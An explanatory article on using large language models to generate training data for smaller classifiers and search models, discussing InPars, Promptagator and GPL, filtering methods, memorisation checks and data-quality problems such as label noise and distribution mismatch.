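# Training data written by large language models for smaller task models: methods and quality problems

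## Why large models write training data for small ones

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it is given. It can do many jobs from written instructions alone, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable or judging whether a document answers a search query. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also had large models write examples of a job, then trained a much smaller and cheaper model on those examples to do the job without the large model. The large model is the generator, and the small one is the task model.

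The procedure has four steps: prompt, generate, filter and train. Li, Bonatti and colleagues (2024), in *Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification*, applied it to sorting texts into fixed categories. Their prompts either only described the task (zero-shot) or also included one to five worked examples (one-shot or few-shot). OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo then wrote 1,000 new examples for each of six tasks. In many versions of the procedure, a program or another model filters out examples that look wrong, such as a search query that does not retrieve the document it was generated from. Finally, Li and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on the generated examples and tested it on real ones.

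Generators do not always supply the same part of a training example. In search, the usual starting point is a real document, and the generator writes a query that the document answers. In classification it is often a label: the prompt asks for an unfavourable film review, and whatever text comes back gets the label "unfavourable". Or the texts already exist and the generator only attaches labels to them. Writing to order and labelling turn out to be separate abilities. On RTE, a task where one has to decide whether one statement follows from another, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 0.345 when Li and colleagues asked it for the answers, yet RoBERTa scored 0.574 after training on examples that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written. (The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false detections.)

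### The price of using the large model itself

GPT-3.5 Turbo, however, did better than the model trained on its examples on four of the six tasks, all except RTE and a task on emotions in tweets. On film reviews, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.956 and the smaller model scored 0.845. Someone who wants the best answers might therefore just ask the large model every time. In 2022, the main reason to use a task model instead was to save money.

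Bonifacio, Abonizio and colleagues (2022), in *InPars*, a method for generating search questions, worked out what a search would cost if a large model read every candidate document. In February 2022 OpenAI charged 0.06 USD per 1,000 tokens for its largest model, a token being a word or a piece of one. With 1,000 candidates of 250 tokens each:

1,000 × 250 = 250,000 tokens

250,000 × 0.06 / 1,000 = 15 USD per search

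By contrast, generating training data is a one-off expense. Bonifacio and colleagues put the cost of generating 100,000 questions at 100 to 300 USD, about the same as 7 to 20 searches in the calculation, although they used a smaller model.

Human labels also cost more than generated ones. Li and colleagues cite an estimate of 221 to 300 USD and about 1,000 minutes for 3,000 labelled sentences from film reviews, compared with 14.37 USD and 46 minutes with GPT-3. But a task model trained on 6,000 generated examples reached only 76% accuracy, compared with 88% for one trained on human-made data. In their own experiments, generated examples helped most where real ones were scarce. Adding them to 100 real examples improved results by 3% to 26%. Adding them to 1,000 real examples improved results on only four of the six tasks, by less than 5% each.

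The 15-dollar figure is badly out of date. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with the cheapest model able to do so has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built an index from the posted prices of 3,208 models and found that the price at constant quality fell by only about half each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates of the decline, which range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold depending on the test and the level of performance.

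*GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a price tracker page, lists OpenAI's top model at 8 USD per million input tokens in November 2026. At that price, the 250,000 tokens in the InPars calculation would cost 2 USD per search. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, gives 2 USD per million for the mid-priced Sol and 0.10 USD for the cheap Luna, or 50 cents and 2.5 cents per search.

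A law office that runs twenty searches a day at 2.5 cents each has little financial reason to train a smaller model, but a shop with a million searches a day would pay 25,000 USD a day. If the model reasons before it answers, the reasoning adds output tokens to the bill. If Luna wrote 200 tokens of reasoning about each of the 1,000 documents, at its output price of 0.50 USD per million tokens, the search would cost 12.5 cents. Zhu found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

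Some organisations also cannot send their users' queries to an outside company. A hospital, for example, can run a small task model on its own machines. The large model that writes the training data then needs at most a sample of documents, which the hospital can choose. If the hospital runs an open model itself for this one-off job, no data leaves the hospital. The remaining reason is delay, which depends on how a search engine works.

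### Search in two stages

A search engine cannot run a slow model over millions of documents for every query. Instead, a fast retriever picks perhaps 100 or 1,000 candidates from the collection, and a slower, more accurate reranker ranks them. The standard retriever is BM25, a formula that scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. It needs no training, but it misses a document that contains "physician" when the query contains "doctor". A dense retriever addresses this problem by turning the query and every document into vectors (lists of numbers) and returning the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. The engine can compute the document vectors in advance, but it has to run the reranker on each candidate after the query arrives, because the reranker reads the query and document together.

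Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021), in *BEIR*, measured retrieval delays on a collection of a million documents. BM25 took 20 milliseconds on a CPU, and a dense retriever took 14 on a GPU. Reranking BM25's top 100 candidates brought the total to 450 milliseconds with a GPU and 6.1 seconds without one, even though the reranker was a six-layer model, much smaller than any GPT. Very large models are also hard to use as dense retrievers because, as Bonifacio and colleagues point out, the model has to process every document in the collection once before anyone can search it.

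Both kinds of model learn from triples, each made up of a query, a document that answers it (the positive) and a document that does not (the negative). Training raises the score of the positive relative to the negative. For a query about caffeine in pregnancy, a model would learn almost nothing from a negative about bridge building. An article on caffeine and sleep is a hard negative, meaning a document that looks relevant but isn't. Developers usually take hard negatives from a retriever's results for the query without checking them, so some are false negatives, documents that are actually relevant.

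Most search models have learned from MS MARCO, a set of real questions from the logs of Microsoft's search engine Bing. It has 8.8 million passages and about 530,000 training pairs, each matching a question with a passage that a human annotator marked as relevant. Thakur and colleagues' BEIR benchmark tests how well such training carries over to other material. Its 18 datasets cover nine kinds of search task and include COVID-19 papers, tweets, financial questions and fact checking. On MS MARCO, the neural models beat BM25 by 7 to 18 points. Across BEIR, the best dense retriever scored 2.8% below BM25 on average, while a reranker on top of BM25 scored 11% above it. Someone with a specialised collection therefore has good reason to want training data drawn from it, but usually has only the documents and no labelled queries.

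The score in these comparisons is nDCG@10, which measures how high the relevant documents stand in the top ten. Suppose a collection holds two documents relevant to a query, and the engine puts them in places 2 and 5. Each contributes 1/log₂(place + 1):

1/log₂(3) + 1/log₂(6) = 0.631 + 0.387 = 1.018

The ideal order puts the two relevant documents in places 1 and 2, for a total of 1 + 0.631 = 1.631. The score is the actual total divided by this ideal total, 0.62. MRR@10, the other common measure, is 1 divided by the place of the first relevant document, here 0.5. If the lower document moved from place 5 to place 3, nDCG@10 would rise to 0.69 and MRR@10 would stay the same. Researchers average both measures over all test queries and often multiply by 100, so a "point" is 0.01.

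Both measures are only as reliable as the human judgements behind them. Documents that no annotator has checked count as irrelevant, and annotators have mostly checked documents that word-matching systems found. When Thakur and colleagues added the missing judgements for the COVID-19 test, the dense retriever ANCE's score rose from 0.654 to 0.735, while BM25's rose only from 0.656 to 0.668.

### What can go wrong with generated data

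Label noise means examples whose label is wrong or whose text does not belong to the task. A generator asked for an unfavourable film review might write, "The first hour drags, but I left the cinema grinning." The program stores this as unfavourable. A classifier trained on many such texts learns to associate "grinning" with bad reviews, and may memorise the errors if training goes on long enough. The equivalent in search is a query paired with a document that does not answer it. A reranker trained on such pairs learns to put useless documents on top.

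Generated examples resemble one another more than real ones do, and this loss of diversity is harder to spot because each example may be fine by itself. A thousand generated restaurant complaints might nearly all be about a rude waiter and cold soup. Even if every label is correct, the classifier has in effect trained on a few dozen examples, and it may well miss a complaint about a wrong bill. Li and colleagues found the most repetition when they sent the same zero-shot prompt every time, and on four of their six tasks that prompt also led to the worst task model. The data was more varied when each prompt named one of 500 topics that a language model had listed beforehand. Diversity mattered less once they mixed in 100 real examples.

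Distribution mismatch is a systematic difference between the generated examples and the inputs the task model will receive in use. Patients might type "amoxicillin rash toddler" into a clinic's search box, while a generator writes "What skin reactions can amoxicillin cause in young children?" The generated queries can all be correct and different from one another, yet still give a retriever no training on short keyword searches. Testing the retriever on more generated queries would not reveal this weakness.

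When Li and colleagues generated questions for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the wording of many questions gave the answer away. One example is "Did the Mars Exploration Rover mission only involve one rover?", where the answer is no. Of 1,000 questions generated from the topic prompts, 230 contained telltale words such as "only" or "significant", compared with 31 of 1,000 real questions. RoBERTa scored 0.19 after training on the generated set. Li and colleagues suspect that it learned to search the question for keywords and ignore the passage. They had the language model rephrase the questions in the way people search online, and the score rose to 0.77, about the same as after training on 1,000 real questions. The keywords can hardly be the full explanation for the low score, since 208 of the rephrased questions still contained them.

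### Query generators before prompting

Researchers used trained models to generate queries before they did so by prompting. Thakur and colleagues tested a method called GenQ, which first trains T5, a language model of modest size, on MS MARCO's human-labelled pairs to produce a query for a given passage. T5 then wrote five queries per document for up to 100,000 documents in a new collection, and a dense retriever trained further on these queries and their documents. This raised nDCG@10 from 0.481 to 0.619 on COVID-19 papers but lowered it from 0.463 to 0.358 on Google users' questions about Wikipedia articles.

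Wang, Thakur and colleagues (2021), in *GPL*, improved on this kind of training, which they call QGen, by changing the labels. QGen treats the passage behind a query as relevant and every other passage as irrelevant. One of their generated queries was "what is futures contract", and among its supposed negatives was a passage that defines the term. GPL has an existing reranker score both passages, and the retriever learns to reproduce the difference between the two scores:

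δ = score(query, positive) − score(query, negative)

The positive scored 10.3 and the false negative 8.2, so the difference between them, δ, is only 2.1, and the retriever has to separate them only slightly. For a passage that mentions futures contracts without explaining them, which scored 0.3, δ is 10.0. On six specialised datasets from BEIR, the average nDCG@10 was 45.2 for a retriever trained on MS MARCO alone, 48.5 for BM25, 48.8 with QGen and 51.5 with GPL. When Wang and colleagues gave QGen the same hard negatives as GPL, its score dropped to 46.3, as expected if many of those negatives were false. GPL still helped when the queries were bad. On financial questions, it stayed about 3 points above the MS MARCO retriever even after Wang and colleagues made the query generator so random that its queries were almost unrelated to the passages.

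Both methods still need half a million human-labelled pairs to train the query generator, and GPL also needs them for its reranker. The generator also learns what a query looks like from Bing's users, regardless of what the new collection contains. InPars instead prompts a large model and needs only three example pairs, while ZeroGen, a prompting method for text classifiers, needs none.

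## InPars: search questions generated from three examples

Bonifacio and colleagues presented InPars in July 2022 at SIGIR, an academic conference on search. The name stands for "Inquisitive Parrots for Search". The method produces a reranker for a collection of documents that has no labelled queries.

The first step is to sample 100,000 documents at random, leaving out any with fewer than 300 characters. For each one, GPT-3 Curie wrote a single question. Curie was one of four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered at the time. OpenAI did not disclose their sizes, but Bonifacio and colleagues inferred about 6 billion parameters for Curie and 175 billion for the largest, Davinci. (Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.)

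Curie generated the questions by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. Drawing each token at random according to the probabilities makes the text more varied. Bonifacio and colleagues tried two ways of doing this and saw no significant difference in the final scores, perhaps because each question already came from a different document. A question ended at a line break or after 64 tokens.

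### The two prompts

The prompt consists of three worked examples and the new document, and only the new document changes from one question to the next. Bonifacio and colleagues wrote two versions. "Vanilla" has three pairs of a document and a question, which they picked at random from MS MARCO's training set. "Guided by Bad Questions", or GBQ, has the same documents and the same questions, but it labels the MS MARCO questions as bad and puts a more elaborate handwritten question before each of them. The first example is about caffeine:

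| | Vanilla | Guided by Bad Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Document (shortened) | Advice to limit caffeine in pregnancy to 200 milligrams a day | The same |
| Question | "Is a little caffeine ok during pregnancy?", labelled as the relevant query | "How much caffeine is ok for a pregnant woman?", labelled as good, then the Vanilla question, labelled as bad |
| Last line of the prompt, after the new document | Relevant Query: | Good Question: |

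Curie continues the text from the last line. With the GBQ prompt, it writes a good question and then a bad one, and the program keeps only the good one.

MS MARCO's questions are reasonable search queries, since real people typed them into Bing, but many need only one sentence of the document and would fit plenty of other documents. The second example in the prompt describes *Passiflora herbertiana*, a rare passion fruit, and its MS MARCO question is "What fruit is native to Australia?" An article on any other Australian fruit would also answer that, yet could end up as the negative in a training triple. The handwritten question asks what *Passiflora herbertiana* is and how it tastes, which hardly any other document will answer. Because the prompt shows both kinds side by side with labels, Curie can most easily continue the pattern by writing a question that depends on more of the document.

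This worked in some of the examples Bonifacio and colleagues give. For a news report on commodity markets, the Vanilla prompt produced "What is the price of gold?" and GBQ produced a question about the effect of commodity funds on metal prices. For a report on a South Korean president's visit to Japan, Vanilla produced "What is the president's position on North Korea?" without identifying the president, while GBQ added the country.

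However, Curie also copied the phrasing of the handwritten questions. One of these was "Information on the Canadian Armed Forces size and history." Bonifacio and colleagues print six GBQ questions for Natural Questions, a test set of Google users' questions about Wikipedia articles, and three of them begin with "Information on". Two of the four they print for COVID-19 papers follow the form of the passion fruit question, "What is ... and how does it affect ...?" One of these, "What is COVID-19 and how does it affect adolescents?", was generated from a survey of teenagers' diets during lockdown, which answers only a small part of it. Ten printed examples are too few to estimate how common such copying is, but they show how three questions in a prompt can shape a training set of thousands.

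### Keeping the likeliest tenth

InPars then throws away 90,000 of the 100,000 questions. The choice depends on the probabilities that Curie gave to the tokens when it wrote them. For a question q with |q| tokens, the score is the mean log-probability:

p_q = (1/|q|) × Σ log p(qᵢ | t, d, q₁ … qᵢ₋₁)

Here qᵢ is the i-th token, t is the set of worked examples and d is the document. The logarithm of 1 is 0 and the logarithm of any smaller probability is negative, so a score closer to zero means a more predictable question.

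Suppose that Curie wrote "What is caffeine" for an encyclopedia entry and "Does caffeine reach breast milk" for a leaflet for new mothers. If each word is one token and the probabilities (invented here) are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6 for the first question, its score is:

(log 0.5 + log 0.8 + log 0.6) / 3 = (−0.693 − 0.223 − 0.511) / 3 = −0.476

With probabilities of 0.3, 0.7, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the second question gets:

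(−1.204 − 0.357 − 1.609 − 0.511 − 0.105) / 5 = −0.757

InPars sorts all the questions by this score and keeps the top 10,000. If the cutoff were −0.6, it would keep "What is caffeine" and drop the question about breast milk.

### Training the reranker

Each remaining question and its document form a positive example. For the negative example, BM25 retrieves 1,000 documents for the question and the program picks one at random, with no check for false negatives (documents that are in fact relevant to the question). If the program picks the question's source document, it draws again, as Abonizio, Lotufo and colleagues (2023) explain in *InPars Toolkit*, a later software release by the same group.

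Drawing negatives from 1,000 documents makes false negatives rarer than drawing from the top ten would, but many of the negatives are easy to tell apart from the positive. The wider draw may well be better overall. Boytsov, Patel and colleagues (2023) repeated the study with smaller rerankers in *InPars-Light* and at first drew negatives from BM25's top 100. The results were "surprisingly poor", so they switched to the top 1,000. They did not investigate why, though false negatives near the top of the list would explain the poor results.

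The reranker is monoT5, a version of T5 that outputs "true" or "false" for a query and a document. Documents are ranked by the probability of "true". Bonifacio and colleagues trained it for 156 steps with 128 pairs in each, half of them positive:

156 × 128 = 19,968

Training made one pass through the 10,000 positive and 10,000 negative examples and took a few minutes on one of Google's specialised processors. Because training was so short, the order of the examples alone could change the final score by up to two points, so InPars averaged three runs. It trained a separate reranker for each collection in two sizes, 220 million and 3 billion parameters.

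### Results on five test sets

Two of the five test sets, MS MARCO and TREC-DL 2020, use MS MARCO's passages. MS MARCO has about 6,900 queries with roughly one relevant passage each, while TREC-DL 2020 has 54 queries with many more judged passages each. Robust04 has 249 queries over 528,000 news articles, and TREC-COVID has 50 queries over 171,000 scientific papers. The fifth is Natural Questions. For every query, BM25 found 1,000 candidates and the reranker reordered them. The scores are MRR@10 for MS MARCO, nDCG@20 for Robust04 and nDCG@10 for the others.

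| Ranking by | MS MARCO | TREC-DL 2020 | Robust04 | Natural Questions | TREC-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 0.187 | 0.488 | 0.424 | 0.329 | 0.688 |
| 220M, generated questions | 0.259 | 0.576 | 0.427 | 0.335 | 0.667 |
| 3B, generated questions | 0.297 | 0.661 | 0.518 | 0.513 | 0.784 |
| 220M, human labels | 0.381 | 0.714 | 0.530 | 0.567 | 0.778 |
| 3B, human labels | 0.398 | 0.751 | 0.609 | 0.633 | 0.795 |
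| 3B, human labels, then generated questions | 0.389 | 0.744 | 0.623 | 0.630 | 0.847 |

All the human labels come from MS MARCO, so the models trained on them had to apply what they had learned to new material in the last three test sets.

Trained only on generated questions, the 3B reranker beat BM25 on all five test sets, by 9 to 18 points. It also beat Curie used directly as a ranker through OpenAI's paid search service, which scored 0.542 on TREC-DL 2020 and 0.725 on TREC-COVID. Curie ranked only 100 candidates in those tests, but with 1,000 it still reached no more than 0.560 on TREC-DL 2020, 10 points below the reranker. Training on Curie's questions had therefore made a model about half Curie's size better at ranking than Curie. OpenAI did not explain how its service worked, so there may have been a better way to rank with Curie.

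The 220M-parameter reranker clearly improved on BM25 on the two MS MARCO test sets, but hardly at all on Robust04 and Natural Questions. On TREC-COVID it scored 0.667, below BM25's 0.688. A difference of two points on 50 queries is no larger than the effect of the training order, so the safest reading is that the reranker added nothing on this test set. The model's small size doesn't fully explain the result, because the same model scored 0.778 on TREC-COVID after training on MS MARCO's human labels, which predate the pandemic. However, it trained on about 530,000 of those labels, compared with only 10,000 generated pairs.

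The 220M model trained on human labels beat the 3B model trained on generated questions on four of the five test sets and was 0.6 points behind on the fifth. Anyone free to use MS MARCO would therefore train on its human labels first and add generated questions as a second stage. However, Boytsov and colleagues point out that the MS MARCO licence excludes commercial training without a separate agreement with Microsoft.

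The last row of the table shows the effect of such a second stage. Training on 10,000 generated questions raised the 3B model's score on TREC-COVID from 0.795 to 0.847, the largest gain in the row. Bonifacio and colleagues attribute this gain to adapting the reranker to COVID-19, which was a new subject for many language models at the time. The score on Robust04 rose by 1.4 points, and the other three scores fell.

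### Where more generated data did harm

The reranker's score on MS MARCO fell slightly, from 0.398 to 0.389, even though the generated questions came from MS MARCO's own passages. Bonifacio and colleagues suggest that the cause was a distribution mismatch. They had sampled passages at random, and the sample included footnotes, advertisements and passages on several topics at once, which seldom appear among the passages that annotators marked as relevant. Further training on questions paired with such passages would make the reranker less suited to the kind of pair used in the test.

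That is plausible, but they offer it as a hypothesis and did not test it. Label noise would have the same effect, since a model that has learned from half a million human judgements gains little from 10,000 unchecked ones. Generating questions only from passages that annotators had marked as relevant could separate the two explanations. If the loss disappeared, the odd passages would be the cause.

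The prompt comparison gives clearer evidence that style matters. On MS MARCO, both prompts used the same passages, so only the wording of the questions differed. Switching from Vanilla to GBQ lowered the score from 0.259 to 0.228 for the 220M reranker and from 0.297 to 0.282 for the 3B one. GBQ's more elaborate questions were worse training data for a test of simple questions. Bonifacio and colleagues had expected this and, in their main results, used Vanilla for the two MS MARCO test sets and GBQ for the other three.

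For those three, they compared GBQ questions about documents from the test collection with Vanilla questions about MS MARCO passages:

| | Robust04 | Natural Questions | TREC-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220M, MS MARCO passages, Vanilla | 0.402 | 0.376 | 0.673 |
| 220M, the collection's own documents, GBQ | 0.427 | 0.335 | 0.667 |
| 3B, MS MARCO passages, Vanilla | 0.548 | 0.487 | 0.761 |
| 3B, the collection's own documents, GBQ | 0.518 | 0.513 | 0.784 |

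Bonifacio and colleagues write that the 3B reranker consistently did better with questions from the collection itself, but on Robust04 it did 3 points worse. Questions from the collection's own documents gave better results in three of the six comparisons. The documents and the prompt changed together, so the table doesn't separate their effects. A 3B reranker can get from 0.688 to 0.761 on TREC-COVID without training on any COVID-19 papers, so much of what it learned from the generated questions must have been a general ability to match questions with passages. The specialised documents added about 2 points.

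Filtering had a larger effect than most of these choices. When Bonifacio and colleagues trained on all 100,000 questions instead of the 10,000 most likely ones, MRR@10 on MS MARCO dropped by 4 points. They measured this only on MS MARCO, to avoid tuning the method on the other test sets, and then applied the filter to every dataset. Boytsov and colleagues also found that keeping a larger number of the most likely questions made their rerankers worse. Bonifacio and colleagues do not report results for a reranker trained on 10,000 randomly chosen questions, so it is unclear how much of the 4-point difference comes from picking likelier questions and how much from other effects of training on ten times as many pairs.

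A better generator, by contrast, helped little. Across the four GPT-3 models, from about 300 million to 175 billion parameters, the 220M reranker's score on MS MARCO rose slowly with the size of the generator. Moving from Curie to the far more expensive Davinci brought only a marginal gain. Bonifacio and colleagues suspect that larger models write more specific questions, which leads to fewer false negatives.

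### Had GPT-3 memorised MS MARCO?

MS MARCO is public, and OpenAI did not disclose whether GPT-3's training text included it. If the model had memorised MS MARCO's questions, InPars would partly be reusing human-made training data, and its success would be weak evidence that the method works for collections without such data.

Bonifacio and colleagues therefore looked for exact matches. Of the 93,200 different questions Davinci had produced, 5,285 (5.7%) were among the million questions in MS MARCO. Most of these were short questions about one thing, such as "what is the fda" or "who is gary young". They then narrowed the search to 6,396 passages that annotators had marked as relevant to some MS MARCO question. For these passages, 725 of Davinci's questions (11%) were in MS MARCO's ground truth. The figures for the smaller models were similar.

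The check shows that most of the generated questions are not word-for-word copies, and Bonifacio and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 either had not been trained on MS MARCO or had not memorised it. The check cannot rule out altered copies. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that blocked every exact copy of training text, but the model still produced memorised content with small changes. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that counting approximate copies can double the measured amount of memorisation. Doubling the 5.7% here would give about 11%, still leaving nearly nine in ten questions without a match.

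Some of the exact matches, however, are probably coincidence. Anyone writing a short question about a passage on the Food and Drug Administration may well come up with "what is the fda". Memorisation would produce the higher rate among the relevant passages, but so would the way annotators chose them. They chose passages that answer a common question, and that question is also the obvious one to write.

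The check did not cover Robust04, Natural Questions or TREC-COVID. Boytsov and colleagues warn that copies of popular search collections could have ended up in the training data of proprietary models.

### What a likelihood filter selects for

The likelihood score measures how predictable a question was, given the document and the three examples. It does not measure relevance directly. A question that fits its document tends to be predictable because the document supplies the subject and many of the words. But "What is caffeine" is also predictable, and it fits thousands of documents. If the filter tends to keep such questions, it counteracts the GBQ prompt, which is meant to avoid them. It also makes false negatives more likely, because several of BM25's 1,000 results may answer the question.

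Likelihood carries some information about quality. Shakeri, dos Santos and colleagues (2020) had used it earlier, in *End-to-End Synthetic Data Generation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering Systems*, to filter generated question-answer pairs. They sorted the pairs by likelihood, divided them into groups of 200 and had a separate model answer the questions. That model's answers agreed with the generated ones more often in the likelier groups. But the score was noisy, and keeping only pairs with perfect agreement would have meant discarding the vast majority. On Natural Questions, filtering raised the share of exactly correct answers from 47.1% to 52.6% with one generator but lowered it from 50.7% to 49.8% with another.

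Their evidence supports the InPars filter only in part. In both of these generators, Shakeri and colleagues scored only the answer's tokens, because the question is usually longer and would have dominated the score. An answer that is likely given the question and the passage has a good chance of being correct, but InPars has no answer to score. Shakeri and colleagues also chose the best five of ten pairs written for the same passage, whereas InPars ranks questions about different documents against one another. Its filter therefore selects documents as well as questions, favoring those in a standard format, for which almost any question is easy to predict, over unusual ones.

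Shakeri and colleagues got slightly better results from adding up the log-probabilities than from averaging them, and they suspected that averaging favours longer text. For example, the invented question about breast milk scored −0.757. If it continued for five more words copied from the leaflet, each with a probability of 0.9, its total would fall from −3.786 to −4.313, but its average would rise to −0.431, ahead of "What is caffeine". The software of Abonizio and colleagues allows for this by dropping questions outside a set range of lengths before it applies the likelihood filter. It can also remove questions that copy part of the document.

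When a language model writes open-ended text, its most likely output is often bad. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, asked 146 people to rate 100 sentences written by GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. The ratings rose with likelihood up to a point and then fell, because the most likely sentences mostly repeated themselves. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) reports that good text has close to the average information content of the model's output, which puts it some way below the maximum probability. In *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026), texts written by beam search, a method that looks for the most likely output, got the lowest average rating from human readers, 2.00 out of 5, compared with 3.26 for text by people. These results make it hard to treat likelihood as a general measure of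 quality, but they do not show that the InPars filter picks bad questions, because a ten-word question about a given passage can go wrong in fewer ways than a story or a news article.

When Boytsov and colleagues read a sample of their generated questions, they found "quite a few" that had little or nothing to do with the passage. They then kept only the questions for which a trained reranker placed the original passage in its top three results. Only about 20% to 30% of these were among the questions that the likelihood filter had chosen. Later work moved towards such tests of relevance. *InPars-v2* (2023) replaced the likelihood score with a reranker's score, and *Promptagator* (2022) kept a question only if a retriever could use it to find the passage it came from.

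## Promptagator: matching the generated queries to the task

Bonifacio and colleagues prompted the generator with the same three MS MARCO documents for every collection. In *Promptagator*, Dai, Zhao and colleagues at Google Research instead wrote a new prompt for each search task, with two to eight examples from that task, because a collection of documents does not determine what queries people will type or which documents they will want to find.

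### Search intent

Dai and colleagues define a search task as a triple:

T = {D, Q, I}

D is the collection of documents, and Q is the distribution of queries, which may be keywords, questions or whole paragraphs. The search intent I is a function of a query q and a document d, with I(q, d) = 1 if d satisfies the need behind q. Most earlier work adapted retrievers to a new document collection and paid little attention to the query distribution and search intent.

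Two retrieval tasks can use the same collection but differ in intent. In BEIR, DBPedia and FEVER both use Wikipedia. The goal in DBPedia is to find the entities that a query refers to, while the goal in FEVER is to find evidence that supports or refutes a claim. For the invented query "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1925", an article on the 1889 World's Fair that mentions the tower's opening would be a good result in FEVER, but not in DBPedia, where the right result is the article on the tower.

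ArguAna is a more extreme case, because the query is an argument and the right result is its counterargument. Wachsmuth, Syed and Stein (2018) built the dataset for *Retrieval of the Best Counterargument without Prior Topic Knowledge* from idebate.org, a website where nearly every point for or against a motion is paired with a rebuttal. They collected 6,753 pairs from 1,069 debates. In one pair, the point defends gun ownership as part of the right to self-defence, and the rebuttal begins, "Burglary should not be punished by vigilante killings of the offender."

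Suppose the collection also contains a second argument in favour of gun ownership. Someone looking for support would want that argument and not the rebuttal, but in ArguAna the rebuttal is the correct result. The same pair of texts can therefore be a positive in one task and a hard negative in the other. ArguAna also counts only one result per query as correct, because Wachsmuth and colleagues assumed that the website's own rebuttal was the best one available.

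Models trained on MS MARCO do badly on ArguAna, where the task is to find a rebuttal to an argument. The reranker that Thakur and colleagues tested beat BM25 on 16 of BEIR's 18 datasets, all except ArguAna and Touché-2020, which also consists of arguments. Dai and colleagues report that BM25 scored 31.5 on ArguAna (nDCG@10, times 100), and that the score dropped to 13.2 when monoT5, a 220-million-parameter model trained on MS MARCO's human labels, reordered BM25's candidates. A likely reason is that models trained on MS MARCO learn to favor passages that answer the query, and an argument on the same side looks more like an answer than a rebuttal does.

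### From a few examples to millions of queries

The generator was FLAN, a Google language model with 137 billion parameters that had been through extra training on tasks described in words. Each prompt consists of example pairs of a document and a query, followed by a new document. Short labels in front of the documents and queries indicate how they are related:

| Task | Before the document | Before the query |
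|---|---|---|
| ArguAna | Argument: | Counter argument: |
| Touché-2020 (debate questions) | no label | Debate: |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | Evidence: | Vexed question: |
| FEVER (claims to check) | no label | Is it true that |
| SCIDOCS (papers that a given paper cites) | no label | The passage is about |

For ArguAna, FLAN takes a text from the collection and generates an argument against it, which serves as the query. The labels reverse those of the actual task, where the document is the counterargument, but this hardly matters because each text opposes the other. The zero-shot version uses the same prompt for all tasks, consisting of the document followed by "Read the passage and generate a query."

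Dai and colleagues drew the examples at random from each dataset's development set. If a dataset had only a test set, they took the examples from it and counted those documents as missed in the evaluation, even if the retriever found them. They sampled up to a million documents per collection and had FLAN write eight queries for each at a temperature of 0.7. A lower temperature makes sampling favour probable tokens more strongly. At 1, a token twice as probable as another comes up twice as often, and at 0.7 it comes up 2^(1/0.7) ≈ 2.7 times as often. Each of the two kinds of prompt produced 29 million queries across all the collections.

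One of the paper's examples starts from an ArguAna text against banning skin-whitening products. FLAN wrote questions such as "What did they try to ban?" and "Is skin whitening racist?" when given the zero-shot prompt. With the few-shot prompt, it wrote a paragraph of argument, which is much closer in form to a real ArguAna query. Across the dataset, the few-shot queries were almost four times as long as the zero-shot ones.

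But the paragraph is not a counterargument. It opens with the document's first sentence, then adds that "the product itself is not racist, but rather the people who use it", which is another reason not to ban it. The query FLAN generated fit the query distribution but not the intent. One example cannot show how often this happened, and Dai and colleagues comment only on the length and style of the queries.

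The task model is a dense retriever with 110 million parameters, initialized from the T5 encoder. It first learns to match two random excerpts from the same web document, which requires no queries. It then trains on the generated pairs in batches of about 6,000. For each query, the documents from the other pairs in the batch serve as negatives. Dai and colleagues cut the batch size to 128 for collections of fewer than 50,000 documents, because a large batch from a small collection would contain several documents relevant to the same query, and all but one would count as negatives.

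Promptagator also trained a reranker, the same size as its retriever, on the generated queries. The reranker's negatives came from the retriever's top 200 results, which are also the candidates it reorders in use.

### Round-trip filtering

After the first round of training on generated pairs, the retriever searches the whole collection with each generated query. A pair stays in the training data only if its source document is among the top K results. Dai and colleagues tried several values of K on MS MARCO and got the best results with K = 1, which requires the source document to rank first. The retriever then continues training on the remaining pairs.

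The idea comes from *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency* (Alberti, Andor and colleagues, 2019), which generates question-answer pairs. In the paper's example, a model picks the answer "1903" from a passage about baseball, and a second model writes the question "when did the red sox first go to the world series". A third model then answers the question from the passage. If it also answers "1903", the pair is kept.

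When they checked small samples by hand, 39% of the examples that passed were correct, compared with 16% of those that failed. The filter therefore improved the data but left most of it wrong. It also lost many good examples. With one set of models, 2.4 million of 8 million examples passed, or 30%. If the samples are representative:

correct and kept: 0.30 × 0.39 = 0.117

correct and discarded: 0.70 × 0.16 = 0.112

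That is nearly half of the correct examples. Training on the filtered data still gave better results than training on the same amount of unfiltered data.

Alberti and colleagues trained their third model on human-labelled questions and answers. Dai and colleagues could not do the same, because a filter trained to find answers would judge ArguAna's pairs by the wrong search intent. They trained their filter only on the generated pairs, including the bad ones it was supposed to remove.

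This can work as long as the errors do not follow a common pattern. Suppose FLAN writes "What are the side effects?" for 40 different medicine leaflets. The retriever turns identical queries into identical vectors, so it ranks the leaflets in the same order for all 40, and only one can come first. With K = 1, the filter removes at least 39 of the 40 pairs. A query about amoxicillin and rashes will probably retrieve the amoxicillin leaflet, because the retriever has learned from many other pairs that a query and its document share specific terms. If FLAN writes a query about something the leaflet never mentions, the same learned pattern leads to a different document. The retriever would have to memorise such pairs individually for them to pass the filter, which is hard when there are millions.

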